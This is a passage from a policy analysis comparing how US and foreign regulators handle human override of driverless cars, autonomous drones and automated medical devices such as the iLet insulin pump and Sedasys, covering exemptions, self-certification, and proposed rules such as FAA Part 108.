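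It is much harder to explain how the brakes could comply. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, told Roy that he saw no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab could comply with the standards. NHTSA's own proposal to change the brake rule also counts against Tesla, because the agency would hardly need to add an exception for cars without pedals if the rule already excluded them. This isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it. But Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) advises manufacturers that the existing brake requirements apply until a final rule takes effect. Tesla may have a better argument in its confidential reply.

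Even a weak argument could help Tesla for a while. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who works on automated vehicle safety, told Roy that Tesla could adopt a "creative interpretation", put large numbers of cars on the road and leave regulators to spend years resolving the matter. Former NHTSA officials said that such disputes sometimes go to court and that the agency has not always won. NHTSA may also change the rules before it resolves the dispute. That would help Tesla with future cars, but the agency would presumably still have to decide what to do about those already built.

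### What self-certification leaves out

To grant an exemption, NHTSA must invite comments and publish its reasons. Tesla self-certified instead, so the public has only an open inquiry and a one-sentence reply. Tesla also needs no federal permission to enter another city, and no exemption terms require it to keep a remote assistant ready to stop each car.

Texas does little to check compliance itself. According to Axios, companies there attest that their vehicles meet the state's requirements, including compliance with federal safety standards. The state does not authorise particular vehicles, and Tesla did not have to notify the motor vehicle department before adding Cybercabs to its fleet. Texas therefore relies on Tesla's word that the car meets federal standards, as does the federal government until NHTSA shows otherwise.

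The difference may grow if Tesla sells the cars. NHTSA barred Zoox from selling its robotaxis to the public, which kept every vehicle under one company's control. Lars Moravy, a Tesla executive, said in October that the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Tesla would keep most of them. Tesla could use software and contracts to keep the ability to stop a customer's car or withdraw it from service, but self-certification does not require it to.

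### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA would prefer to settle the issue by changing the rules. In Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the law firm counted eight rulemakings that would revise ten standards. They build on a term NHTSA defined in 2022, "manually operated driving controls". The usual method is to keep a requirement for vehicles that have such controls and to write an exception, or a different test, for those that do not. Some of the main changes are these:

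| Standard | Change for vehicles without driver controls | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gear selection (No. 102) | No display of the gear position | Proposed |
| Windscreen defrosting and wiping (Nos. 103 and 104) | An exception from requirements that serve a driver | Proposed |
| Brakes (No. 135) | No hand- or foot-operated control | Proposed |
| Rear visibility (No. 111) | Functional requirements for detecting test objects | Planned |
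| Stability control (No. 126) | Requirements that do not assume a driver at a steering wheel | Planned |
| Occupant protection (Nos. 201 and 208) | A review of the sun-visor requirement | Planned |

The current rear visibility standard ensures that a driver can see certain objects behind the car. Under its plan, NHTSA would write requirements for a car with no driver to detect those objects. The Center for Auto Safety wanted something similar from Nuro, evidence that the software replaces the driver's senses as well as the mirrors. Most of the other planned changes remove a piece of equipment without testing the software in its place.

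Under the brake proposal, Crowell & Moring explain, engineers testing a car without a brake pedal would measure its stopping distance from the moment the driving system sends the electronic command to brake. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, and do so mechanically, so that a loss of power could not release it.

NHTSA also wants every passenger to be able to see the brake warning light, which today only the driver has to see. It tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. NHTSA wrote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how passengers, who would have no brake pedal, should be able to make the car stop. According to Sidley, the agency intends to address this through its power over defects for now and through performance standards later.

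The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents state and provincial licensing and law enforcement officials, urged NHTSA to work out how passenger stop controls and on-board braking would function together before it drops the manual brake. The association wanted to keep a manual brake for passengers and first responders to use in emergencies. It agreed with NHTSA that a signal from outside the car should not be the only way to apply the brakes, and added that remote operators should hold driving credentials wherever they work.

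For passengers, a button that asks the software to stop may be a reasonable compromise, since it avoids much of the danger of someone stamping on a pedal at speed. The industry has recommended something similar for years. ANSI (2020), the US standards institute, described voluntary guidance from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which favours an emergency stop function, a call function or both in driverless fleet cars. The group's director compared them to the buttons in a lift, which let passengers stop it and ask for help but not control it. A button like this is less suitable for first responders, because a firefighter who needs to move or secure a damaged car may need a control that works when the software does not.

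NHTSA extended the deadline for comments on the brake proposal by 30 days, to August 26 (NHTSA, 2026). In September, the agency said that it expected to finish its updates "in the coming months" and that existing standards would remain in force until then.

### Why exemptions could become unnecessary

Once the rule no longer requires a brake pedal, a car doesn't need an exemption to leave the pedal out, so NHTSA has no exemption to attach conditions to. Zoox needed exemptions from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA has proposed or announced changes to all but the one on window glass. A similar car with conventional glass might not need an exemption if the final rules are broad enough.

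The practical effect on Zoox's conditions would be large:

| Condition | Zoox's exemptions | Self-certified car | Car under rewritten standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal decision before paid service | Yes | No | No |
| Production limit | 2,500 a year | None | None |
| Time limit | Two years | None | None |
| Remote assistant ready to stop the car | Required in the 2025 demonstration | No federal requirement | None proposed |
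| Sale to the public | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stopping-distance standard | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Crash reporting and defect recalls | Apply | Apply | Apply |

The rewritten standards and self-certification look almost the same in this table. The main difference is that under the rewritten standards, a company could leave out the pedal without having to defend a strained reading of the rule. The public would also have had a chance to comment on the change, though not on any particular car.

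Crash reporting would continue because a standing NHTSA order covers vehicles with automated driving systems, and the agency plans to turn much of that order into a regulation. But Zoox's monthly demonstration reports also covered events such as lost connections and unplanned human help, which can reveal a problem before a crash hurts anybody.

### The wait for performance standards

NHTSA hopes eventually to test the driving itself. It is helping to fund A2SCEND, a three-year consortium created for this purpose through a partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering body SAE. According to the regulatory agenda quoted by Sidley, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies", or what an automated driving system must be able to do, and assess them with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". It would also choose measures to track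 safety outcomes for each competency.

Repeatable tests are easy to write for brakes but difficult to write for driving. An engineer can run the same stopping test on the same surface many times. If a driving test always has a cyclist swerve at the same point, a company can tune its software to that scenario and learn little about how it handles other cyclists. Varying the scenario measures the software's ability better but makes it harder to give two cars equally difficult tests.

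The work is still at the pre-rule stage, and Sidley doubts that NHTSA will finish it under the current administration. The equipment rules, however, could change within months. If both estimates are right, for several years companies will be able to sell cars without human controls, with no exemption conditions and no federal driving test.

AV STEP, a programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025, might have covered part of this gap by offering companies possible exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most applicants, according to Crowell & Moring. The National Safety Council, a charity, wanted participation to be mandatory. Companies had little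 reason to join a voluntary programme once they could expect to build the same cars without it.

In the longer run, performance standards could protect people better than exemptions do. They would apply to every automated car, including those that don't need an exemption because they keep a steering wheel. They would also test how well the car drives, which NHTSA left out of its safety comparison for Nuro.

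### Permanent laws for driverless vehicles

Most other countries require approval before a new vehicle model reaches the road, as Roy notes, so a carmaker there could not launch a model by certifying it itself. Germany, the UK and the EU have also written standing rules for driverless vehicles. These rules can impose on every company the kind of terms that NHTSA negotiates with one.

Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act is the most explicit about human control. It requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor need not watch the whole journey. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor's decision. If the supervisor instructs a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself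 in a minimal risk condition instead.

Although the German law allows the vehicle to drive at moments when nobody is watching, it also requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails, since the supervisor can then no longer stop it. No published term of Zoox's demonstration permission required this.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets approval requirements for fully automated vehicles, leaves more to the manufacturer. It requires a remote operator only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. The operator can request a safe stop but may not drive the vehicle. Passengers must also have a way to request a safe stop, a question NHTSA left open.

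The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on authorising vehicles and licensing operators. If nobody on board is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The Act leaves the details of that oversight, including any duty to stop the vehicle remotely, largely to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. Parliament did set a benchmark for the driving, which NHTSA's equal-safety test lacks. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

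Countries have also been negotiating common rules through the United Nations. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle rules, which was due to vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and keep monitoring its vehicles once they are in use. The negotiators prepared one version for countries that approve vehicles in advance and another for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

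## What have aviation regulators waived for drones?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The regulation provides for such flights, so an operator can get permission for one without an exemption. The American rules for small drones have no equivalent term. The FAA has instead waived some of the rules about the pilot.

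The European definition of an autonomous drone depends on whether the pilot can intervene, regardless of how sophisticated the drone is. A simple drone on a fixed route would count if its pilot could not intervene, while a drone that plans its own route would not count if the pilot could still call it back. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the term differently in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). According to EASA, an autonomous drone flies safely without a pilot because artificial intelligence helps it cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone follows a route the operator set beforehand and needs a pilot who can take over when something unexpected happens.

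A drone can meet the legal definition with none of the abilities that EASA describes. The operator has to show that the drone is safe enough without a pilot, and how the operator shows this depends on the category of flight.

### Where Europe allows autonomous flight

The regulation sorts flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. In the specific category, an operator can skip the full application if its flight matches one of two standard scenarios.

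| Type of flight | Main limits | Permission | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Under 25 kg, normally in the pilot's sight, within 120 metres of the ground | None beforehand | No |
| Specific, standard scenario | A precise list of precautions | A declaration, valid for two years | No |
| Specific, other flights | Whatever the authorisation sets | Authorisation from the national authority | Yes |
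| Certified | Includes flights over crowds and flights with passengers | Certified drone and operator | Yes |

In the open category and the standard scenarios, the pilot must be able to maintain control of the drone unless the link is lost. EASA excludes autonomous drones from the open category because they need more checking than the category's system allows, and nobody reviews open-category flights in advance.

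For most flights in the specific category, the operator must name a remote pilot. For an autonomous operation, the operator must instead allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. Those tasks include avoiding crewed aircraft and ending the flight if continuing it may endanger anyone. Since nobody can intervene during the flight, the operator has to make sure that software can do both.

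An experienced company can obtain a light UAS operator certificate, which may let it authorise its own flights. The certificate does not expire, though the authority can revoke it. A holder could presumably approve its own autonomous operations if the certificate's terms covered them. It would still have to assess the risk, but no regulator would review that assessment before take-off.

### How the European risk assessment works

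Applicants must describe the flight, identify the risks on the ground and in the air, and propose precautions that make the flight as safe as crewed aviation. The European Commission also requires applicants to consider how far the people at risk can assess and control that risk. People under a delivery route can do very little about the risk, so this factor should count against flights over the public.

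Most applicants use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The 2025 version, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), sets numerical targets for harm to people who are not involved in the flight:

- fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours
- fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves apart
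- one mid-air collision per billion flight hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart

The method has ten steps. After describing the flight, the operator gives it a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Precautions such as a parachute can lower the class. If the class stays above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category. The operator then rates the chance of meeting other aircraft, based on factors such as altitude and distance from airports, and adds precautions against collision.

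The two ratings together give an assurance level from I to VI. The higher the level, the less often the operator may lose control of the flight and the more evidence it must supply. The operator then shows how it will keep the drone out of neighbouring areas, addresses 17 safety objectives and compiles the evidence for the authority.

A rough calculation shows why the permitted rate of losing control varies so much. The expected number of deaths per flight hour is the rate at which the operator loses control multiplied by the average number of deaths each time. If one loss of control in 1,000 killed somebody in a thinly populated area, the operator could lose control once every 1,000 hours and still just meet the ground target. Over a city, if one in ten killed somebody, the limit would be once every 100,000 hours.

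Under these targets, a human override counts in a drone's favor only if it makes deaths or collisions less likely, and the assessment must also consider the risk of human error. In principle, a company could win approval for an autonomous drone by showing that its software meets the same target without a pilot. This approach is more coherent than requiring a pilot regardless of the risk, but it relies heavily on the company's estimates of rare failures.

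### What the FAA can waive

The FAA's *Part 107* (2025) defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated without the possibility of human intervention from on board. A person can therefore override a small drone only remotely, and three rules determine how well that override works.

Under section 107.31, the pilot or a visual observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars or a camera. They must know where it is and which way it is heading, watch for other aircraft, and check that it is not endangering anyone. Section 107.35 bars a person from flying or observing more than one drone at a time. Section 107.19 requires the pilot to be able to direct the drone.

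The FAA can waive the rules that require a pilot to keep a drone in sight and fly only one at a time, but not the duty to direct the drone. The eCFR's list of waivable rules also includes the duty to give way to other aircraft, but not the ban on flying close enough to them to create a collision hazard.

An ordinary waiver can therefore remove much of what helps a pilot notice danger, and the ability to respond is less useful if the pilot learns of the danger too late. An observer, a radar or a sensor on the drone has to detect what the pilot can no longer see.

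A flight under a 49 U.S.C. 44807 exemption, the route for parcel delivery, falls outside Part 107 altogether unless the exemption specifies otherwise. The holder's duty to keep control then depends on the exemption's terms and on any other aviation rules that still apply to the flight. Finding out whether a delivery drone has a human override therefore requires reading the exemption.

The best-known approvals removed people from the flying site but kept a remote pilot. In January 2021, American Robotics became the first company with FAA permission to fly automated drones commercially with no pilot or observer nearby. The permission covered rural areas below 400 feet, and a remote pilot still had to carry out safety checks before flight. In September 2023, the FAA authorised Zipline to deliver packages beyond its operators' sight around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas. Amazon received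 similar permission for College Station, Texas, in May 2024, after showing the FAA that its drones could detect and avoid other aircraft by themselves.

These approvals let software do more of the work than it would if a pilot had to keep the drone in sight. Amazon's drone, for example, does not rely on a person to spot a helicopter. But in each case the company kept someone responsible for the flight, so none of the three is a clear American example of what European law calls an autonomous operation.

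FAA permissions for drones are becoming routine. According to the agency's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), seven drone operators now hold certificates under Part 135, the rules for smaller commercial air carriers. The FAA has also started using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster and with less labour.

### One pilot, several drones

A company saves little by automating its drones if it needs a pilot for each one. Both European standard scenarios allow only one drone per pilot, though the European risk assessment can cover several drones at once. The FAA has no general ratio and sets the number in individual approvals.

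The time when a pilot must neglect one drone to help another grows faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs its pilot's attention 1 percent of the time, at random moments. With *n* drones in the air, the share of time when at least two need attention at once is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. For 12 drones, this is about 0.6 percent, or 22 seconds in every hour. For 30 drones, it is 3.6 percent, or a little over two minutes. Making the fleet two and a half times as large therefore increases this time almost sixfold.

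This calculation is probably too optimistic, because drones in the same fleet tend to have problems at the same time. A thunderstorm, a network failure or a bad software update could affect all 30. EASA recommends looking for such shared failures when several drones fly relative to each other, as in a light show. The average workload is also a poor guide to a safe ratio, because the pilot might have almost nothing to do for months and then have to choose which of 30 drones to save.

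A high ratio of drones to pilots can still be safe if the drones need little from the pilot. If each drone can land safely by itself, the pilot's main job may be to ground the fleet, and one command could do that for 30 drones as easily as for one. But a pilot cannot take over 30 drones at once. A regulator who approves a high ratio is therefore relying on the software to do most of what a pilot with one drone would do, even if the pilot keeps the legal duty to direct every aircraft.

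### What happens when the link fails

A lost link takes away the override in mid-flight, whatever the permit requires. The details differ between drones, but the sequence is usually similar:

1. **Detection.** The drone and the control station exchange signals continually. If the drone receives none for a set period, it treats the link as lost. A short period causes needless emergency returns, while a long one lets the drone carry on without supervision.
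2. **Preset action.** The drone may hover or circle while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it follows an instruction that the operator chose before take-off, such as flying back to the launch point or to a safe landing site.
3. **Return or landing.** If the link comes back, the pilot may be able to resume control. Otherwise the drone completes the instruction by itself. A drone without enough battery to return has to land sooner.

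The preset action can itself be dangerous. A drone flying straight home may cross a building site where a crane went up that morning, and one that lands where it is may come down on a road. The operator has to anticipate these problems because the drone may lack the sensors or software to detect them.

Part 107 requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard after a loss of control, but lets the pilot choose how. There is a good case for this flexibility, since returning home may be best over farmland but a poor choice near a heliport. But the FAA may learn that a plan was bad only after the link fails.

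The European rules for standard scenarios are more detailed. Before a flight beyond visual line of sight, the pilot must program the boundaries of the flight into the drone, and an active system must keep the drone inside them. The pilot must also check that the means of ending the flight works. If no observer is watching the airspace, the drone must stay within one kilometre of the pilot and must follow a pre-programmed path whenever it is out of sight. The operator must test its emergency procedures in flight or in a realistic simulation. Training for the standard scenarios includes recovering a drone after a simulated loss of the link.

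The operator must also keep uninvolved people out of a buffer around the flight area. For flights out of sight, the buffer must be at least as wide as the distance the drone is likely to travel after someone triggers the means of ending the flight. The buffer protects people even when the override works too slowly. Keeping people out is much easier over an empty field than along a suburban delivery route.

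Regulators have chosen not to treat a drone that has lost its link as an autonomous operation, although the European definition, read literally, would cover it because the pilot cannot intervene. The UK has kept the same definition, but the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, excludes pre-programmed emergency procedures and gives an automatic return home after a lost link as an example. An early draft of the European guidance, EASA's *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, also excluded flight phases in which the pilot could not intervene because the connection had failed.

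The exclusion is practical because any drone with a radio can lose its link. Without the exclusion, a hobbyist whose drone flew itself home after losing its link would be conducting an autonomous operation, which the open category forbids. But drones fly without an override more often than the legal category suggests, and whether the operator planned the flight that way makes no difference to a person underneath.

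Regulators have accepted these flights on narrow terms. The drone usually has a limited battery and a simple instruction meant to end the flight. A drone that continued delivering parcels for hours after losing its link would need a different justification.

### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules that would replace most individual permissions for flights beyond visual line of sight. The drone industry had wanted this for years. Its trade association, AUVSI, complained in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" limited how far companies could expand.

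Companies would need a permit for lower-risk operations with limited fleets, or a certificate for larger or riskier ones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, certificated operators would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary to ensure safe conditions. Neither position would require an FAA pilot certificate.

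| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene | Remote pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required | Not required |
| Flight out of sight | Needs a waiver | Needs a permit or certificate |
| Several drones per person | Needs a waiver | FAA decides case by case |
| Weight limit | Under 55 pounds | Up to 1,320 pounds |
| Giving way | Drone gives way to all aircraft | Some crewed aircraft give way to the drone |
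| Reports of lost communication | No specific duty | Required |

The FAA has therefore proposed to keep a person who can intervene, but its summary doesn't specify what that person must be able to do. A coordinator who can steer the drone around a kite has far more control than one who can only order it to land. The more limited coordinator would resemble the remote assistant in Zoox's robotaxi service, who can stop a car but can't drive it through traffic. The number of drones per coordinator matters just as much, and the FAA would set that number case by case.

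Operators would have to show the FAA where they intend to fly and roughly how many flights they expect each day. They would need adequate communications coverage in the area and procedures for when they lose contact with a drone. They would have to report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorised areas. Part 107 requires a report within ten days only if a flight seriously injures someone, makes someone lose consciousness, or causes more than $500 of damage to other property. The proposed reports would give the FAA a much better idea of how often the override fails, including when nobody gets hurt.

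*Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the larger change as moving the burden of compliance from individual pilots to the organisation that operates the drones. That organisation would also take over responsibility for training. CSIS thinks this better reflects how corporate drone programmes work.

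Holding the company responsible seems right for most decisions that affect safety, because the company chooses the drone, the software, the lost-link procedure and the number of staff on a shift. A pilot with 20 drones on a screen controls none of these, so it would be unfair to hold that pilot solely responsible when one of the drones crashes.

Using flight coordinators without pilot certificates may also weaken a safeguard against unsafe flights. Under Part 107, the remote pilot is the "final authority" on the operation of the drone. The FAA can take away the pilot's certificate, which gives the pilot a personal reason to refuse an unsafe flight. A coordinator would have less to lose and perhaps less standing to argue with a manager. The Transportation Security Administration would check coordinators' backgrounds, possibly including their fingerprints and criminal records, but this protects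 against sabotage, not poor judgment in the air.

As of December 3, 2026, the FAA had not issued the final Part 108 rule, which the White House had been reviewing for almost five months. The statutory deadline is December 7, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA could still change what it requires of flight coordinators.

### Who should get out of the way?

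Pilots of crewed aircraft have objected most to the proposed right-of-way rules. Under Part 107, a small drone must give way to every other aircraft unless it has a waiver. Under the proposal, a drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position through ADS-B Out (the standard system) or an approved alternative. The drone would still have to give way near airports during take-off and landing, in the busier controlled airspace around larger airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

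This would shift part of the human override to the other aircraft's pilot. If a crop duster without a transmitter met a delivery drone over a field, the crop duster's pilot would be responsible for avoiding the drone. That pilot has full control of the crop duster but may not see a small drone in time, and the flight coordinator might not know the crop duster is there.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way. The agency reported in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) that numerous commenters had practical concerns about crewed aircraft giving way to drones. Others warned that rules that change from one area to the next would confuse pilots. According to CSIS, general aviation groups, which represent private and other non-airline flying, argue that many older aircraft cannot reasonably carry the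 equipment. They believe that drone operators, as the newcomers, should be responsible for avoiding collisions.

Some drone manufacturers say it is unrealistic to expect a drone to detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. The FAA proposed to require this only in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas, but some in the industry consider even that too much and would prefer more crewed aircraft to carry transmitters. Their argument has some force, because a cheap transmitter could make an aircraft visible to every drone nearby, while a sensor protects only the drone that carries it. Many commenters favoured portable devices that cost less than ADS-B Out.

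However, a transmitter can fail without the pilot noticing. The aircraft would then lose its right of way, and nearby drones would lose their best means of detecting it. The FAA seems aware of this problem. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked whether existing devices can warn users that they are not working, and whether requiring such a warning would have drawbacks.

According to CSIS, a more basic flaw is that the proposal bases detection requirements on the number of people on the ground. That number affects how much harm a falling drone does, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are overhead. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over places where hardly anyone lives. The proposal would therefore require the least detection equipment in some of the places where a drone is likely to meet an aircraft it cannot otherwise detect. CSIS recommends requiring independent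 detection wherever there is a meaningful risk of such encounters and encouraging more crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions.

The FAA's long-term plans favour the industry's side of the argument. Its 2026 strategy says that aviation should move from "looking out of plexiglass windows for collision avoidance" to electronic awareness, and that automation should reduce reliance on individual decisions. Daleo (2026) reports in *The Great Drone Debate* that critics are also concerned about enforcement. A drone company can promise to keep a trained coordinator on duty, but the FAA needs enough inspectors to check that it does, and in 2026 the agency was still planning to create a specialised workforce for the job.

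## Which medical devices treat patients without a human able to step in?

The FDA approved some of the devices in this section and cleared others after finding them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. It did not have to waive a human-override rule for any of them, so they are weak precedents for setting aside a legal requirement for human control.

These medical devices are more useful as precedents for judging a machine by its own decisions. The FDA reviewed clinical trials of machines that controlled the treatment themselves, whereas NHTSA's safety comparison for Nuro's delivery pod did not consider how well the pod drove. Approval also allows more freedom than an exemption does, because an approved device has no production cap or fixed end date.

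An implanted defibrillator, an automated insulin pump and a sedation machine called Sedasys show how far this has gone. All three leave people some ability to intervene:

| | Implanted defibrillator | iLet insulin pump | Sedasys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone with a suitable magnet, or a clinician | The wearer | The clinician at the bedside |
| Veto an action beforehand | Nobody, in practice | Nobody, for individual automatic doses | The clinician sets the dose rate |
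| Take over | Paramedics, with an external defibrillator | The wearer, by disconnecting and injecting insulin | The clinician |
| Undo | Impossible | Sugar counteracts the insulin | No antidote, but the drug wears off in minutes |

### Implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator monitors every heartbeat. If the heart beats faster than a set rate for a set time, the software analyses the signal to determine whether the rhythm is dangerous. The device may first try a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless. If that fails, or the rhythm is very fast, the device charges and delivers a shock, often within 10 to 20 seconds of the rhythm starting. It then checks the heartbeat again and can repeat the shock a limited number of times.

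During ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous of these rhythms, the heart stops pumping and the patient faints within seconds. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with each minute without a shock. To approve each shock, a clinician would have to watch the patient's heartbeat day and night and respond almost instantly.

A magnet held over most implantable defibrillators suspends their shocks until it is removed, while pacing for a slow heartbeat continues. Ambulance crews and surgical teams use magnets for this purpose. A clinician can also reprogram the device or permanently switch off its shocks, as some patients request near the end of life. But few patients are holding a magnet when the device starts charging, so the magnet mainly prevents further shocks.

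### The iLet insulin pump

Most automated insulin pumps need the wearer to enter settings and count the carbohydrate in each meal. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, needs only the wearer's body weight to start. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and calculates how much insulin to give. At meals the wearer reports whether the carbohydrate content is less than usual, usual, or more than usual, and the pump immediately delivers about three-quarters of the insulin it estimates the meal will need.

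The wearer can move the glucose target slightly up or down but cannot set or change a dose. Anyone who disagrees with the software's dosing can stop the pump and inject insulin by hand, but the software would have no record of the injection when it restarted.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compared the iLet with usual care for 13 weeks at 16 US centres. The trial randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet and 107 to continue their existing treatment with a continuous glucose monitor. Participants were 6 to 79 years old, and about 30 percent of the usual-care group already had a partly automated pump.

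| Result | iLet | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over recent months | Fell from 7.9% to 7.3% | Stayed at 7.7% |
| Median share of time with very low glucose (below 54 mg/dL) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia per 100 participant-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| Unscheduled visits | 64, by 53 people | 12, by 9 people |

The iLet clearly improved glucose control, keeping users in the target range for about 2.6 more hours a day than usual care would have. The trial was too small to show whether the iLet makes severe hypoglycaemia, when low glucose impairs someone so badly that they need another person's help, more or less common. The rates correspond to about ten events with the iLet and three with usual care, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.39).

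The sensor data are more reassuring, suggesting that the iLet added at most about half a minute a day of very low glucose on average. The unscheduled visits show that people using an autonomous pump still needed human help, though some probably happened because the device was new to them.

In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet's dosing software as substantially equivalent to Control-IQ, an insulin controller whose users enter their own settings (FDA, 2023). The FDA's summary, which covers all 440 people in the trial, reports two cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Russell and colleagues report none, presumably because both cases occurred among the adults on a faster-acting insulin, whom they left out of their main comparison.

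Both involved failures of the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin. Software cannot replace a blocked tube, so the wearer has to notice the problem and fix it.

The clearance covers prescription use, with compatible sensors and pumps, by people aged 6 or over who have type 1 diabetes. The software can give at most 3 units of insulin in one automatic correction based on the sensor, 24 units for a meal and 30 units in any single dose. If the sensor fails, the pump keeps giving background insulin based on the wearer's past needs and accepts finger-prick readings, but the wearer should restore the sensor as soon as possible.

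The iLet must also meet the requirements in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which apply to every controller of this type. Manufacturers need clinical data, a training plan and a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely. The controller must maintain safe treatment when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and record commands, alarms and lost connections. These requirements do not include a manual dosing mode or a remote supervisor.

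Some manufacturers offer manual dosing anyway. Insulet's Omnipod 5, for example, has both manual and automated modes, according to FDA (2025). The FDA has therefore accepted pumps with and without manual dosing under the same rules, and wearers who want to set their own doses can choose a pump that lets them.

### Sedasys

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Too much propofol can make a drowsy patient unconscious and stop their breathing, so the drug's US label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, wanted a gastroenterologist and nurse without that training to be able to give propofol.

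According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the clinician chose a dose rate and Sedasys managed the infusion. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It prompted the patient to squeeze a handset and limited dose increases if the patient was slow to respond. It paused the drug if oxygen began to fall, and later resumed at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, Sedasys stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

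Staff could also press a button for an extra dose, and in the main trial they did so at least once in 77 percent of colonoscopies with Sedasys. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between these doses. If staff requested one while the patient was short of oxygen or not breathing, it warned them but did not block the dose. The automatic limits therefore protected patients from the machine's infusion better than from a clinician's mistake.

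The trial compared Sedasys with sedatives given by hand in 1,000 patients at eight sites. Among colonoscopy patients, 5 percent had a significant drop in oxygen with Sedasys, compared with 15 percent under usual care. But across both procedures, 12 Sedasys patients (2.4 percent) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 (1.0 percent) under usual care. None of the Sedasys patients died or went to hospital as a result. The difference in deep sedation could be due to chance, but an anaesthetist would know how to handle this problem, while a gastroenterology team might not.

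An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys, a computer-assisted propofol sedation system, with conditions. The FDA rejected it the following year and the company appealed, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, a report from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 on stricter terms. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site to respond to an emergency, and the person giving the sedation had to have special training and could not take part in the procedure.

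The company could have had the on-site requirement removed by completing two studies successfully. One would have tested, in 866 patients, whether staff responded to alarms, and a single confirmed failure could have kept the requirement in place. The other would have followed 7,430 patients to show that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than one in 1,000.

The FDA lists both studies as terminated. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales, so nobody established whether the machine was safe without an anaesthesia professional nearby. The requirement to have one nearby may have hurt sales, since it reduced how much a clinic could save on anaesthesia staff.

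### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

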